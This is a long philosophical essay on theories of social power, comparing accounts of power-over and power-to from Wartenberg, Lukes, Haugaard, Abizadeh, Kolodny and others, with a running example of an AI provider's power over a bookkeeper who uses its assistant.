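An ability theorist can describe the provider's power over the bookkeeper by comparing what each can do to the other. The American philosopher Thomas Wartenberg thought that looking at two parties was not enough. In *The Forms of Power* (1990), he proposed a "field theory", in which one person often has power over another because of what other people around them do. He also denied that power-over is a kind of power-to, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the two were fundamentally different concepts.

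In *Social Power and Education*, Tanabe (1998) adapted Wartenberg's theory to schools. He used the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s separate definitions to distinguish power as the ability to do or affect something from power as command or control over others. A hurricane that can flatten a town has power only in the first sense, because Tanabe reserves the second for relationships between people or groups. He adds that the second sense draws attention to social inequality.

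The hurricane example shows that power-to is a wider concept than power-over, but ability theorists already believe that. Killing is likewise a wider concept than murder, since hurricanes can kill but cannot murder, yet murder is still a kind of killing. Wartenberg's account of how power-over works is a more serious challenge to their view.

### Control over someone's options

Wartenberg defines A as having power over B when A constrains B's *action-environment*, meaning the courses of action open to B and the consequences of each. Dahl's definition instead concerns what B ends up doing. Suppose Dahl threatens to fail Jones for not reading the book, and Jones stubbornly leaves it unread and fails. The threat did not change whether Jones read the book, so Dahl's measure M is 0. But on Wartenberg's definition Dahl had power over Jones, because before the threat Jones could skip the book and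 still pass, and afterwards he could not.

This case is a problem for the ability theorists' argument, which began by defining power over B as the ability to get B to do things, because Dahl could not get Jones to do anything. The ability theorist can repair the premise by defining power over B as the ability to determine what B does or what B *can* do. Dahl was able to make it impossible for Jones to skip the book and still pass. That is an outcome, so the rest of the argument needs no change.

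Tanabe restates Wartenberg's definition as control of B's "social situation", which has an objective part and a subjective part. His example is a man who would like to travel abroad. If the man loses most of his money, he can no longer afford the trip. If he only believes he has lost it, Tanabe thinks the trip is still unavailable to him, because he does not know he could go. Tanabe also counts the trip as unavailable if the man knows he has the money but never considers spending it on travel because his sick child needs hospital care.

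This last step goes too far. The father could buy a ticket, but he doesn't want to. If every option that someone would never consider counts as closed, we can no longer distinguish people who can't do something from people who won't. Tanabe has a good reason to include people's values, since a power holder can influence them, as Lukes argued in 1974. But an ability theorist can count this as one of the holder's abilities (A can get B to stop wanting x) without claiming that B has become unable to do x.

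Tanabe also wants to cover power that nobody visibly uses. He describes an accountant whose client has lost money on one investment and made it back on another. She does not tell him about the gain, because her policy is not to report changes that barely affect a client's overall position. She has done nothing unusual, but she controls what he knows about his own finances.

"Control" can mean two things. Someone who controls a room's temperature may be able to set it, even if she never does, or she may be setting it now. If Tanabe means that A *can* determine B's options, he has defined power-over as an ability, and the classificatory reduction follows. If he means that A is now determining them, he commits Morriss's exercise fallacy, because A would lose power over B whenever A left B alone. The two readings are hard to tell apart in the case of the accountant's standing policy, because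 she is shaping what her client knows by carrying on as usual.

### The teacher and the admissions office

Wartenberg's main example is a teacher's power over a student. A teacher who sends a student out of the room for talking out of turn has plainly used power. But Tanabe notes that teachers rarely need to do this. Students usually wait their turn because they know the teacher will grade their participation.

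A grade gives the teacher this power because other people act on it. She cannot admit students to a college or turn them away, but she can affect which colleges they are able to attend because admissions officers choose applicants partly by their grades. Employers may also use grades to choose applicants. None of these people need to have met the teacher or care how her students behave in class. Wartenberg called this kind of power *situated*, the outsiders *peripheral agents*, and their coordinated behaviour a *social alignment*.

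Dahl's measure can show how much a person's power depends on the outsiders. Suppose a teacher tells a student, Priya, to rewrite an essay or take a C. Priya wants to go to a selective college, and all ten colleges on her list look at grades. The chance that she will rewrite the essay is 5 in 100 if the teacher says nothing and 95 in 100 if the teacher makes the demand, so M = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Now suppose all ten colleges stop looking at grades and use their own entrance examinations instead. The teacher makes the same demand and can still give the same C, but the chance that Priya will comply is now 15 in 100, so M = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The teacher has lost most of her power over whether Priya rewrites the essay, although neither of them has changed.

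The number of outsiders matters too. If only one of the ten colleges had stopped considering grades, Priya would have had nearly as much reason to comply as before, but if nine had, she could have applied to those and ignored the threat.

Grades also affect how students see themselves. Tanabe describes a young man who thinks of himself as "only a 'C' student" and therefore never considers applying to a prestigious college. He has accepted the teacher's judgement of his abilities, partly because others treat such judgements as authoritative.

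The teacher is also limited by her dependence on outsiders. If she gave top marks to any student who washed her car, and the colleges found out, they would stop trusting her grades and she would lose the power they had given her. Wartenberg discussed these constraints on the holder of power, and also how subjects can weaken that power by finding people outside the existing alignment. Priya might do this by finding a college that admits students based on a portfolio.

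The ability theorist replies that the admissions officers explain where the teacher's ability comes from, but that it is still an ability. A traveller can pay in dollars at a foreign market only if the stallholders accept them, but the traveller still has the ability to pay. In Morriss's terms, the teacher has ableness, which depends on circumstances, and the admissions officers are part of her circumstances. Morriss made the same reply in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* to a later critic who stressed how much people depend on one another. He held that this is a substantive point about social life and does not affect the concept of power as ability.

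A distinction the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis makes in *The Capitalist Cage* supports this reply. He imagines a cathedral whose walls can support each other only because of its roof. The roof gives the walls this power but does not have it. He regards confusing what confers a power with the power itself, or with whoever has it, as a form of the vehicle fallacy. By the same reasoning, the teacher has the power over Priya even though the admissions officers give it to her.

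Vrousalis argues that structural domination always involves a third party besides the dominator and the dominated, which he calls a regulator, so he is not defending the ability account. The regulator may be a person, a social role or a norm that people have absorbed. In one example, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price for getting her out. He would have treated another man the same way, and a man could as easily have fallen in. In a second version, someone pushes only women into pits. Vrousalis considers only the second version structural domination. The man at the edge can extract the same price in both, so a list of what he can do to the woman would not distinguish them.

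An ability theorist can add the person who pushes women into pits to the inventory. But listing "can push women into pits" and "can charge for rescue" separately does not show that the second ability depends on the first. To show this, the theorist has to say what the man who charges for rescue could do if nobody pushed women into pits, which means describing the relations among three people. An inventory of abilities is therefore useful for judging someone's situation only if it records what each ability depends on, which is the information Wartenberg wanted theorists to look for. This requirement is not an objection to the classificatory reduction.

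Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, uses Wartenberg's peripheral agents to argue for a stronger conclusion. She thinks a mugger who points a gun at someone in a park does not dominate the victim if the police would pursue him like any other criminal, because he has only a passing opportunity. If the society tolerates the mugging of women, in her view he does dominate the women he notices there, because his power over them will survive the arrival of a witness or a call to the police. The people who tolerate the mugging do not themselves dominate the women, but they help keep the relation in place. Gädeke thinks domination without such support could exist, at most, between the only two inhabitants of an island.

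The two muggers have the same gun but different abilities, because only one can rob women and go unpunished no matter who is watching. An ability theorist can therefore capture most of Gädeke's distinction as a difference in the range of conditions under which each mugger could succeed. Her claim that women in the tolerant society are dominated even when no mugger is around, because the norms deny them equal standing with men, is harder to capture. No particular agent holds power over the women in that case, so it falls outside power-over as most theorists define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on domination attributes to Wartenberg a related minority view that domination is fundamentally a relation between groups, and that individuals dominate one another only as members of those groups.

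On Wartenberg's approach, a researcher would also need to know about the people around the bookkeeper, because how much power the provider gains from being able to suspend her account depends on them. A week's suspension could ruin her if her clients have come to expect same-day answers because rival firms all use AI assistants, but it would only be a nuisance if they were happy to wait.

### Power for the subject's benefit

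Under Lukes's 1974 definition, A has power over B only when A acts against B's interests. This definition had influenced philosophers of education. Patricia White concluded that exercising power is always objectionable, and Nicholas Burbules called power a kind of social pathology. Tanabe found it odd that, since teachers have power over students, this seemed to imply that there is always something wrong with teaching.

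He tested the definition on a mother who forces her sick child to take medicine. She appears to be using power over the child, but she is acting in the child's interests. Burbules answered that mother and child seem to be in conflict in the short term but are not in the long term, so this is not really a case of power. Tanabe replied that the short-term conflict is real, because the child has an interest in not swallowing something that tastes foul. If power requires a conflict of interests, the mother both has and lacks power over her child, depending on how far ahead we look. Defining power as control over someone's options avoids this problem, because the mother controls the child's options whether or not the medicine works.

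Wartenberg distinguished two ways of using power for the subject's benefit. In paternalism, the holder overrides what the subject wants in order to protect them, as the mother does. In what he called *transformative* power, the holder uses power over the subject to make them more capable. He drew this idea mainly from feminist writing on mothering, and his other examples were apprenticeship, therapy and Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues bullies young men into confusion so that they will learn to think for themselves. Tanabe adds that the aim is for the subject to stop needing the holder's power. A driving instructor with dual controls can stop the car at any moment, but succeeds when the pupil can drive alone.

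An ability theorist can accept all of this. She need not assume that power harms anyone, so the mother and the instructor are counterexamples to Lukes's 1974 definition but not to Morriss's. The ability account can also define transformative power by comparing two dates. Between the first lesson and the last, the pupil's power-to rises and the instructor's power over the pupil falls to nothing. By this test, the bookkeeper's provider is not exercising transformative power, because after a year she can do more but the provider also has more power over her. The result would be different if the assistant had taught her to read foreign tax rules herself.

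Transformative power is hard to recognise in advance. A domineering teacher who will eventually make his pupils independent may look, for years, like one who enjoys being obeyed. Tanabe concedes that people can use paternalism as an excuse for domination, but answers that someone who is not trying to benefit the subject is not being paternalistic. This keeps paternalism distinct from domination, but it makes the classification depend on the power holder's intentions, which the subject cannot easily check. Changes in the subject's abilities are easier to observe, but only after they have had time to happen.

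### What Lukes changed in 2005

Lukes cited Wartenberg's examples when he revised his theory for the second edition of *Power*. He now said that his 1974 definition had been a mistake. He had confused power with its exercise and left out people who are powerful because they can advance the interests of others. He had also considered only pairs of actors and assumed that each had a single set of interests, but a husband may dominate his wife in some of their dealings and not in others.

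Lukes started again from John Locke's definition of power as being able to make or receive any change, and added being able to resist change. The resulting definition is broad enough to include passive powers, which people do not choose to use. For example, someone who knows French cannot help understanding a French remark, and a starving person has the power to recover if given food.

Lukes used two Latin words from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza to place power-over within this broad concept. *Potentia* is the power of anything in nature, including a person, to exist and act. *Potestas* is the power that someone has when another person is in their power. Lukes accepted the classificatory reduction without reservation, describing *potestas* as a sub-concept of *potentia*, namely the ability to have others in your power by constraining their choices and so securing their compliance.

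Lukes's definition of power-over is in one way narrower than Wartenberg's, because it requires both that the holder be able to impose a constraint and that the subject comply with it. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones unless he reads the book, and Jones fails the course instead, Dahl has constrained him but, on Lukes's definition, has no power over him in the matter. Wartenberg's definition seems better here, because the threat leaves Jones worse off even though he resisted it.

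Lukes's main concern was still domination, which he defined as the ability to constrain people's choices in a way that prevents them from "living as their own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he adapted from Spinoza. He conceded that the line between domination and other kinds of power-over is hard to draw. A law that makes people wear seat belts, he wrote, may be a case of justified domination rather than beneficent power. The answer depends on whether having to wear a seat belt interferes with a driver's life in a way that matters, and a list of what legislators are able to make drivers do can't settle that.

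Lukes therefore accepted that power over others is a kind of ability, but resisted judging it only as an ability. His disagreement with Morriss over how to judge societies shows why. Morriss had separated two complaints that people might make about their society: that they lack the power to meet their needs (powerlessness), and that they are in the power of others (domination). Morriss thought that if people would have had more power under different social arrangements, that alone condemns the society, even if nobody intended or foresaw the result. Lukes agreed that the powerful are not behind every case of powerlessness, and called the assumption that they are the "paranoid fallacy". But he denied that the two complaints are as separate as Morriss made them. He argued that people call their powerlessness an injustice rather than a misfortune because they believe that somebody is in a position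 to reduce it.

Lukes has shown that we cannot judge a society by its citizens' abilities alone. A drought and a government that withholds grain may leave farmers with the same abilities, but the farmers have a grievance against someone only in the second case. Yet the government is answerable partly because it could release the grain, which is an ability. An ability theorist who also counts what governments and landlords can do can therefore meet part of his objection, but still needs some account of who owes what to whom.

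Lukes quotes a passage from Spinoza that raises a harder problem. Spinoza listed several ways of having someone in your power. If you tie him up, or take away his weapons and means of escape, you control only his body. If you frighten him, or put him so deeply in your debt that he would rather please you than himself, you also control his mind, but only while his fear or hope lasts. He may also be your dupe, so that his judgement depends on what you tell him.

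Suppose each of these methods gets the same man to hand over his savings. Every power holder then has the ability to get him to do so. The ability theorist can still distinguish most of the cases by what the victim is able to do. The man in chains cannot leave, while the grateful man can leave once he stops caring what his benefactor thinks. The deceived man is harder to distinguish because he is free to leave, has the money to live elsewhere, and may have every ability a well-informed man has, except that he does not know he has a reason to go. Ability theorists could, and probably should, count being able to find out the truth as a further ability. But someone would have to think to look for that ability, and the deceived man would not report that he lacked it.

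In 2010 the Irish-based political theorist Mark Haugaard asked whether Lukes's new position was consistent. Lukes had long held that power is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people will always dispute its proper use because applying it involves moral and political judgements. Yet power as the ability to make, receive or resist change doesn't seem to involve such judgements. Haugaard also pointed out, following Morriss, that Lukes now made room for power-to but analysed it in far less depth than power-over.

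Lukes can answer the worry about contestedness, because in 2005 he located the dispute in rival ways of understanding power-over rather than in the general concept of ability. People can agree on what an ability is and still disagree, on moral grounds, about whether a given employer dominates a given worker. He also thought that comparing how much power people have overall always involves value judgements. A judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one who can impose only a wide range of lesser sentences, because a death sentence matters more to the person who receives it. The complaint about depth is fair, but it concerns what Lukes chose to write about and does not show that his views conflict.

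### Haugaard's conceptual tools

Haugaard agrees with Lukes's decision to give up on an agreed definition of power, but he rejects Lukes's reason, that power is an essentially contested concept, because this still assumes that there is one concept to contest. In *The four dimensions of power*, he treats power as what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept. Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Many games have winners and losers, but a child bouncing a ball alone is playing a game that nobody wins. Games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, without all sharing one feature. Haugaard thinks that coercion, authority, power-to and power-over are related in this way.

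Haugaard also denies that the word "power" always involves a moral judgement. A Christian may use "Christian" as praise, while an atheist sociologist uses it only to describe. The sociologist Émile Durkheim shocked readers in 1897 by writing of some groups' "aptitude" for suicide. He wanted to study suicide as a social fact and leave his disapproval aside. Haugaard thinks researchers can likewise describe how power works before they judge it.

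On this view, words are tools, and a definition is good if it helps someone do a particular job. Haugaard takes an example from sailing. Sailors used to call the left side of a ship "larboard", but in a gale it was hard to tell a shout of "larboard" from a shout of "starboard", so the British Admiralty eventually ordered them to say "port" instead. The new word was better because it was easier to distinguish, not because it was the true name of the left side. Haugaard concludes that looking for the best general definition of power is as absurd as looking for the best carpenter's tool.

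This conclusion affects the two reductions differently. The classificatory question remains, because although theorists may define power-to and power-over to suit their purposes, whether everything that fits one definition also fits the other is then a matter of logic. Haugaard's treatment applies better to the evaluative question, because different purposes call for different information. An economist who wants to know whether people's lives are improving may do best to count what they can do. A trade union deciding whether to strike needs to know who could replace its members and who could afford to wait.

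The comparison with ships has a weakness. Everyone on board wants to avoid the rocks, so they can agree on which word works better, although it was the Admiralty that decided when sailors would stop saying "larboard". An employer and a worker may have no shared purpose by which to judge a definition of power. Lukes raised a similar concern in 2005, arguing that the way people think about power can help keep existing power relations in place. If a company persuades its customers to think of power only as what its product lets them do, they may never ask what the company can do to them.

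### When both sides gain

By 2012, Haugaard was arguing that power over others can be positive-sum when it is part of a social structure. The parties to a positive-sum relation together gain more than they lose, and each may end up better off, whereas in a zero-sum relation one party's gain equals the other's loss. Dahl's police officer is a simple example. The officer has power over the drivers at a busy crossroads, since they stop when they would otherwise have gone on. Suppose each driver would be stuck in the junction for five minutes without the officer, but waits only one minute with the officer there. Every driver is then subject to the officer's power and saves four minutes.

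Elections work in a similar way over a longer period. The losing party has to obey laws it voted against, so the winners have power over it. But by accepting defeat, the losers help maintain a system in which they may win next time and the other side will then have to accept defeat. They therefore keep an ability they would not have if everyone ignored the results.

An ability theorist can easily describe these cases. It is hard to say what the losing party gets in return for its defeat without mentioning what it will be able to do later. The systemic view of power that Haugaard described in 2010 also fits the ability account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his phrase that social systems "confer differentials of dispositional power on agents", which means they give some people more abilities than others. This view explains how abilities are distributed while still treating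 power as ability.

The word "sum" is more of a problem. Dahl found no way to add up power over different things, and the same difficulty arises here. The driver saves four minutes but can no longer choose when to cross. It is easy to say which of these matters more, but much harder to weigh the effects of a law that makes a religious minority richer and forbids it to teach its own language. Anyone who calls this power positive-sum has already judged how much the language is worth.

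Haugaard argued in 2012 that domination and emancipation work through the same processes. He applied this claim to Lukes's three "dimensions" of power and to a fourth, drawn from Michel Foucault, which concerns how people's habits and sense of themselves are formed. Keeping issues off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz had treated as a hidden way of protecting the powerful, can also make justice possible. For example, a council may refuse to debate a tax because a banker would dislike it, while a constitution may stop the same council from debating whether to close a minority's places of worship. In both cases, rules prevent some people from raising an issue they care about. Likewise, schools can use praise, repetition and example to train children to take turns or to regard themselves as naturally inferior.

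Haugaard went further and described domination as parasitic on emancipation. His example is the exploited worker who needs the wage. If he is right, it makes little sense to condemn power-over as such or to hope for a society without it.

His claim is also a problem for the evaluative reduction, at least if we count only the holder's abilities. A school that can train children to take turns can probably train them to feel inferior, and its abilities are the same whichever it does. The ability theorist's best reply is to look at what the children can do when they leave. This works well for schools, but less well where the subject gains abilities and remains in the holder's power, because the subject will still seem to have those abilities for as long as the holder chooses not to interfere. The bookkeeper never gets to set the provider's prices, whereas the losing party in an election has a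 chance to govern later, when the winners will have to obey its laws.

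## Whether ability is itself social, from Pansardi to Abizadeh (2012–2025)

Most theorists on both sides had assumed that power-over involves at least two people, but that a person can have power-to alone. The political theorist Pansardi (2011) challenged the second assumption in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, published in the *Journal of Political Power* in 2012. She argued that power-to also refers to social relations, since what people can do in a society depends on what others do or allow. On her view, the two terms name two aspects of one concept, social power.

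A carpenter's power to build a staircase depends on other people, though it looks like a purely personal ability. He can build one only if a timber merchant sells him wood, the owner lets him into the house and nobody steals his tools. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, finds the same dependence in the power to lift boulders. Someone who lives among other people has this power partly because they are not inclined to stop him, and property rules help explain why they are not.

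Pansardi goes further in a passage quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*, writing that power-to and power-over "refer to the same social facts" and that both consist in "the changing of someone else's incentive structure" and in obtaining a specific outcome. This is close to Dowding's definition of social power, and it fits the timber merchant well. By offering money, the carpenter gives the merchant a reason to hand over the wood. We can describe the sale by its outcome, as the carpenter's power to get timber, or by the person whose conduct he changes, as his power over the merchant.

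It fits the other people in the example less well. Passers-by leave the carpenter's tools alone because of incentives that came from the law and their upbringing, not from him. The owner of the house can refuse to let him in, so the carpenter's dependence on the owner gives the owner power over him. An ability can therefore depend on other people in several ways, and we can't tell who has power over whom just from knowing that it does.

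Morriss replied in the same journal that Pansardi had made an important point about social life, but not about the concept of power. All the bread in a town may come from one bakery, but "bread" does not mean "something from the bakery". Similarly, a sailor shipwrecked alone on an island can build a hut, and "can" means the same there as in a city, where he would also need land and a permit.

He also wanted a narrower understanding of power-over and a richer vocabulary for power between people. If changing someone's incentives to get an outcome is enough for power-over, a customer who pays the asking price for a car has power over the dealer, as does a robber who takes the car at gunpoint. Morriss also noticed a problem with adding up such powers. If a buyer can afford B's car or C's car but not both, it is unclear how much power she has over B. Her position is easy to state as a power-to,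 since she can buy either car but only one.

In her rejoinder, Pansardi argued that a relational interpretation best captures how social and political theorists use the concept of power. That gives political scientists a good reason to ignore the shipwrecked sailor, but it doesn't show that he has no abilities. Pansardi and Morriss disagree less than their definitions suggest, since both accept that people in a society depend on one another for most of what they can do. Pansardi includes this dependence in the concept of power, while Morriss can count it among the circumstances that determine a person's ableness. On either view, a useful description of an ability has to specify whose help it requires and whose opposition it could withstand.

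### Assistance and resistance

In *The Grammar of Social Power* (online 2021, print 2023), Abizadeh proposed a way to record this information. According to its central formula, which Kolodny (2023) quotes in *Partners and Patients*, an agent V has social power with respect to an outcome O if V can effect O "with the assistance of agents X, despite the resistance of agents Y". The formula has four places, for the holder, the outcome, the helpers and the opponents.

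Suppose Mina has written a memoir that her brother doesn't want published. Mina is V, and the memoir's publication is O. The publisher and the printer are X, because she cannot publish the book without them. Her brother is Y, because the book will come out even though he will threaten to sue.

Mina has power *despite* her brother, but she may have no power *over* him, since she cannot make him withdraw his threats, read the book or speak to her again. To test whether she has power over him, we have to make O something he does. If O is "her brother drops the lawsuit" and she can bring that about, she has power over him in this matter, even if he doesn't resist and gladly drops it as soon as she asks.

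Weber's definition did not separate power over people from power despite their resistance. According to Kolodny, Abizadeh rejected two claims that go back to Weber: that all social power is power to overcome resistance, and that all social power is power over others. Mina's publisher is a counterexample to the second claim. It publishes the memoir because it expects to make money, and she could not order it to do so. Her power to publish is social because it depends on other people's cooperation, but it does not give her power over the publisher. This also gives Pansardi much of what she wanted, a thoroughly social ability, without treating every such ability as power over others.

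Abizadeh calls power of this kind "power-with", and his 2025 paper shows how little of it each person may have. Three assassins want to push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. None of them can move the car alone, but any two can, and all three push. Dahl's measure M is 0 for each assassin, as it was for Jones's teacher and father, because the other two would have succeeded without him. The cases differ because the teacher's threat and the father's were each enough alone, while no assassin can ensure the outcome by himself.

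To explain what each man contributes, Abizadeh borrows a test from legal theory. An action plays a causal role if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result. Here the smallest sufficient sets are the three pairs:

- first and second assassin
- first and third assassin
- second and third assassin

The first assassin belongs to two of these pairs, and each would fail without him, since one man cannot move the car. He is therefore a partial cause of the death. Ana's vote is likewise a partial cause when her committee of three passes her motion unanimously. She helped to pass it, even though her vote was not decisive.

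The assassins do have power over the victim, but three neighbours could free a grateful driver's car from a snowdrift in the same way. Each neighbour would share in a power that nobody could exercise alone and that is not power over anyone.

### Partners and patients

Kolodny objected, among other things, that Abizadeh's formula makes all agential power social. The shipwrecked sailor can move a boulder with nobody's help and against nobody's resistance. If the last two places can be empty, the formula fits his ability and every other ability an agent has. Requiring *possible* resistance would not exclude him, because he could move the boulder despite the protests of a small child, if one were there.

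In Kolodny's revised scheme, V's social power with respect to O is V's capacity to effect O with the assistance of X, "thereby affecting patients Y". X are the partners in his title, and the patients are the people the outcome affects, whether or not they object. The definition no longer mentions resistance. The two schemes differ on the following cases.

| Holder | Outcome | With whose help | Despite whose resistance (Abizadeh) | Affecting whom (Kolodny) |
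|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | Her memoir comes out | Publisher and printer | Her brother | Her brother, other relatives, readers |
| The AI provider | The bookkeeper's account stops working | The provider's engineers | The bookkeeper, if she objects | The bookkeeper and her clients |
| Shipwrecked sailor | A boulder moves | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The sailor has no social power on Kolodny's scheme, because his boulder affects nobody else. Morriss's man who shows his wallet to a thief also lacks power on this scheme, because the holder of power must still bring about an outcome, and the man does not bring about the robbery.

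The revision also accounts for people who have no wish to resist. Lukes worried that such people disappear from studies of power, and the bookkeeper's clients might disappear from a list of opponents, since it would never occur to them to oppose a company they have not heard of. But Kolodny's scheme counts many trivial abilities as social. Someone who can play the radio with the window open can affect the neighbours, and the scheme doesn't distinguish between mildly annoying them and keeping them awake all night. It also omits what Barry cared about most, how much opposition a holder could overcome. We can record both Abizadeh's fourth place and Kolodny's, and anyone who wants to know how secure a power is will need both.

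### Three tests for using power

Both schemes concern agents who bring about outcomes. In 2025 Abizadeh argued that people can also have power over outcomes they do nothing to bring about. He started from the idea that an agent's power is the capacity to obtain what it might want, and proposed three tests.

The *welcome test* has two versions. We decide whether someone has successfully used power by asking whether they favoured what happened. A would-be leader who orders a crowd to march and is loudly refused has caused the refusal, but she has not successfully used power, because she did not want it. We decide whether someone *has* power over an outcome by asking whether it would happen if they came to favour it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, and he could not get rid of it without changing the law. He still had it, because he would have got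 his way if he had wanted to.

Under the *intentional-action test*, the outcome must come about through something the agent intentionally does. Under the *linkage test*, the agent's favouring the outcome must help explain the intention behind the action. Without the linkage test, someone could count as exercising power whenever a side effect of their conduct happened to please them.

On Abizadeh's account, an agent can exercise power without intending the outcome itself. In one of his cases, a film producer uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him, so they defer to his artistic judgement on set. Years later, a court sends him to prison. He intended neither outcome, but he welcomed the deference because of the same wish to subordinate women that led him to commit his crimes. Abizadeh concludes that the producer exercised power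 in producing the deference but not in bringing about his own imprisonment. The linkage test therefore meets part of Lukes and Haglund's objection to the word "deliberately" in Dowding's definition, while still excluding accidents.

It works less well for a tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives, not about how they affect his subjects. Abizadeh has to say that this tyrant favours his actions together with their effects, because he favours being effective. But a tyrant might not care whether his orders had any effect, and his subjects would be just as badly off. It is simpler to say that such a tyrant *has* power over his subjects, because he could do what he liked with them if he ever wanted anything. We need the linkage test only to decide which results count as his exercise of that power.

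### The godfather who says nothing

Abizadeh calls power that satisfies all three tests *agential*. *Elicitory* power needs to satisfy only the welcome test. His main example is a mafia godfather whose men carry out his wishes without a word from him. A police officer is building a case against the godfather, who doesn't know about it. The men guess that he would want the officer dead, so they kill the officer. They would try to do whatever he wanted.

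Barry warned against confusing people who exercise power with "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others", a phrase Abizadeh quotes. Dowding would call regular beneficiaries systematically lucky. But Abizadeh thinks the godfather's passivity is a sign of his power. Other mafia bosses have to bribe, plead and check up on people, and they envy him because he is powerful enough not to need to.

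The godfather's men might obey him for various reasons, and Abizadeh separates these because some are harder for his opponents to explain than others. Dowding can easily accept that a *vengeful* godfather, who would punish men who failed him, has power, since he could act if he needed to. In his interview with New Philosopher, Dowding also counted reputation as a resource, as when a bully eventually stops because a stubborn child never gives way. Abizadeh answers that the godfather would have the same hold over his men even if they were wrong about him and he had no means of revenge, because their obedience depends on what they believe he would do.

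A *figurehead* godfather cannot punish anyone, and his men know it. They serve him because rival gangs would destroy them if he fell, and because guessing one man's wishes keeps them coordinated. His power depends on outsiders, as the teacher's does on the admissions officers in Wartenberg's example. An *old* godfather has outlived his rivals and cannot leave his bed. His men are so used to serving him that they can't imagine doing anything else.

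An ability theorist might answer that even the old godfather could presumably whisper an instruction. If his men would obey it, he has an ordinary ability he has not needed to use. This is a good reply for many cases in which people seem to get what they want passively.

Another of Abizadeh's examples is harder to dismiss in this way. In an imagined society, people notice how those with light skin would like to be treated, and try to oblige. A man with darker skin uses lightening cream and starts to get the treatment he wants. He has exercised power, since he got this result by acting on purpose. His light-skinned neighbour has always been treated this way without doing anything. If we say that the first man has power and the second has only luck, we attribute power to the man who has to work for a lesser version of what the other already has.

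### Telling power from luck

Abizadeh does not think that everyone who benefits from a social arrangement has power. If a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden, you are merely fortunate. So are people with a reliable supply of clean water, even though they benefit every day, because the pipes would still bring them water if they came to prefer kombucha. They would have elicitory power only if what they got changed with what they wanted.

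This test can settle some of the cases that Barry and Dowding discussed. Lukes and Haglund illustrate Barry's view by supposing that Mexico's interests are closer than Costa Rica's to those of the United States. On that view, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. Abizadeh's test gives the same answer if American policy would have stayed the same had Mexico wanted something else, but a different answer if officials in Washington would have adjusted the policy to suit Mexico.

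Dowding's own example was British farmers after the Second World War. He told New Philosopher that they made up about 2 per cent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet Labour and Conservative governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so farmers and governments wanted the same things. If most farmers had wanted to sell their land for housing, a government that needed home-grown food would probably have refused to allow it, which supports Dowding's conclusion that the farmers were lucky. If ministers had changed policy to please them, we would have reason to think the farmers had power.

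Similarly, in New Haven, the question about the committee of prominent citizens becomes whether Mayor Lee would have made different proposals if its members had wanted different things. A researcher might look at what Lee did after the committee's members or their opinions changed.

Dowding wanted to separate power from luck partly because they call for different interventions. Someone could save the police officer by changing the godfather's mind, even if the godfather never gives an order. Changing the minds of lucky farmers would achieve nothing, because the government was not acting on their wishes.

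The test gives a less convincing result for Abizadeh's "immobile little capitalist", a small business owner whose family responsibilities would keep him from leaving if taxes rose. Hundreds of other owners would leave, so the government keeps taxes low. The immobile owner gets the low taxes he wants, although his own wishes have no effect on the government. Abizadeh still thinks this owner has power, because if small firms came to need better-educated workers, he and the other owners would prefer higher taxes that paid for schools, and the government would raise taxes.

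But this compares two situations in which *all* the owners change their minds. If only the immobile owner came to want higher taxes, nothing would happen, just as the pipes would go on supplying water to someone who wanted kombucha. Abizadeh lets everyone's preferences change together, so he risks attributing power to Dahl's chameleon, the senator who always joins the majority. He would presumably answer that the owners' preferences move together because they occupy the same position in the economy, whereas the chameleon adjusts to the others. That explains why outcomes so reliably match what the immobile owner wants, but it does not show that he can obtain anything he would not get without wanting it.

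A better conclusion is that the owners have power as a group, and that the immobile owner is lucky to belong to it. This is also closer to Barry's later view. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003), he argued against Dowding that capitalists collectively have power over governments, and that nobody can plausibly deny this while accepting that voters collectively have power over politicians. He was therefore willing to attribute power to a class whose members are often passive.

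Abizadeh hesitates over how far to blame someone like the immobile owner. He argues that responsibility does not depend only on choice, since we resent friends who are indifferent to us even though they did not choose to be. He therefore thinks that people whose preferences cause others to serve them can owe an account of themselves, though the state should not punish them for it. He suspects that resentment is out of place toward those who merely share the preferences that produce this result, although others might still ask them to help prevent it. This division makes more sense if they have less power than the godfather, or none.

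Elicitory power also requires a change to the ability account. In the argument for the classificatory reduction, power-to meant the ability to bring about outcomes, but the godfather does nothing to bring about the officer's death. If he has power over the outcome, power-to must include what people can obtain as well as what they can do. The reduction still holds, because having your wishes served by others is one way of obtaining outcomes. But a researcher who listed only what the old godfather could do might miss most of his power.

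### Whose ability it is

Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines power over people and power over things in the same way. An agent A has power over a subject S, with respect to an outcome, to the extent that A can voluntarily determine whether S exists or behaves in a way that produces that outcome. S can be another person, a piece of wood or A herself, as when someone has the self-discipline to get up early. The definition includes the subject as a separate term, as a relational theorist would want, but power is still a capacity of A.

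He arrived at it partly by criticising the German philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that power works by influencing the reasons on which other people think and act. On Forst's view, a dictator who frightens a dissident into silence has power over her, but if he has to lock her up, this more likely shows that his power has broken down. Gilabert replies that the threat works only if she believes he can imprison her, and that this ability is already power. The ability also doesn't depend on her reasoning, since the dictator can lock her up whatever she thinks.

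If the dictator's power over the dissident is an ability, it is *his* ability. A complete list of what he can do would include imprisoning her, but a list of what she can do need not include anything corresponding to it. Imagine two dissidents in different countries who can currently go to the same places, publish the same articles and meet the same friends. In one country, the dictator could have the writer arrested at any moment but has no plans to do so. In the other, the courts would stop the government from arresting her. Someone who compared only the two writers' present opportunities would find no difference, although only the first writer is in somebody's power.

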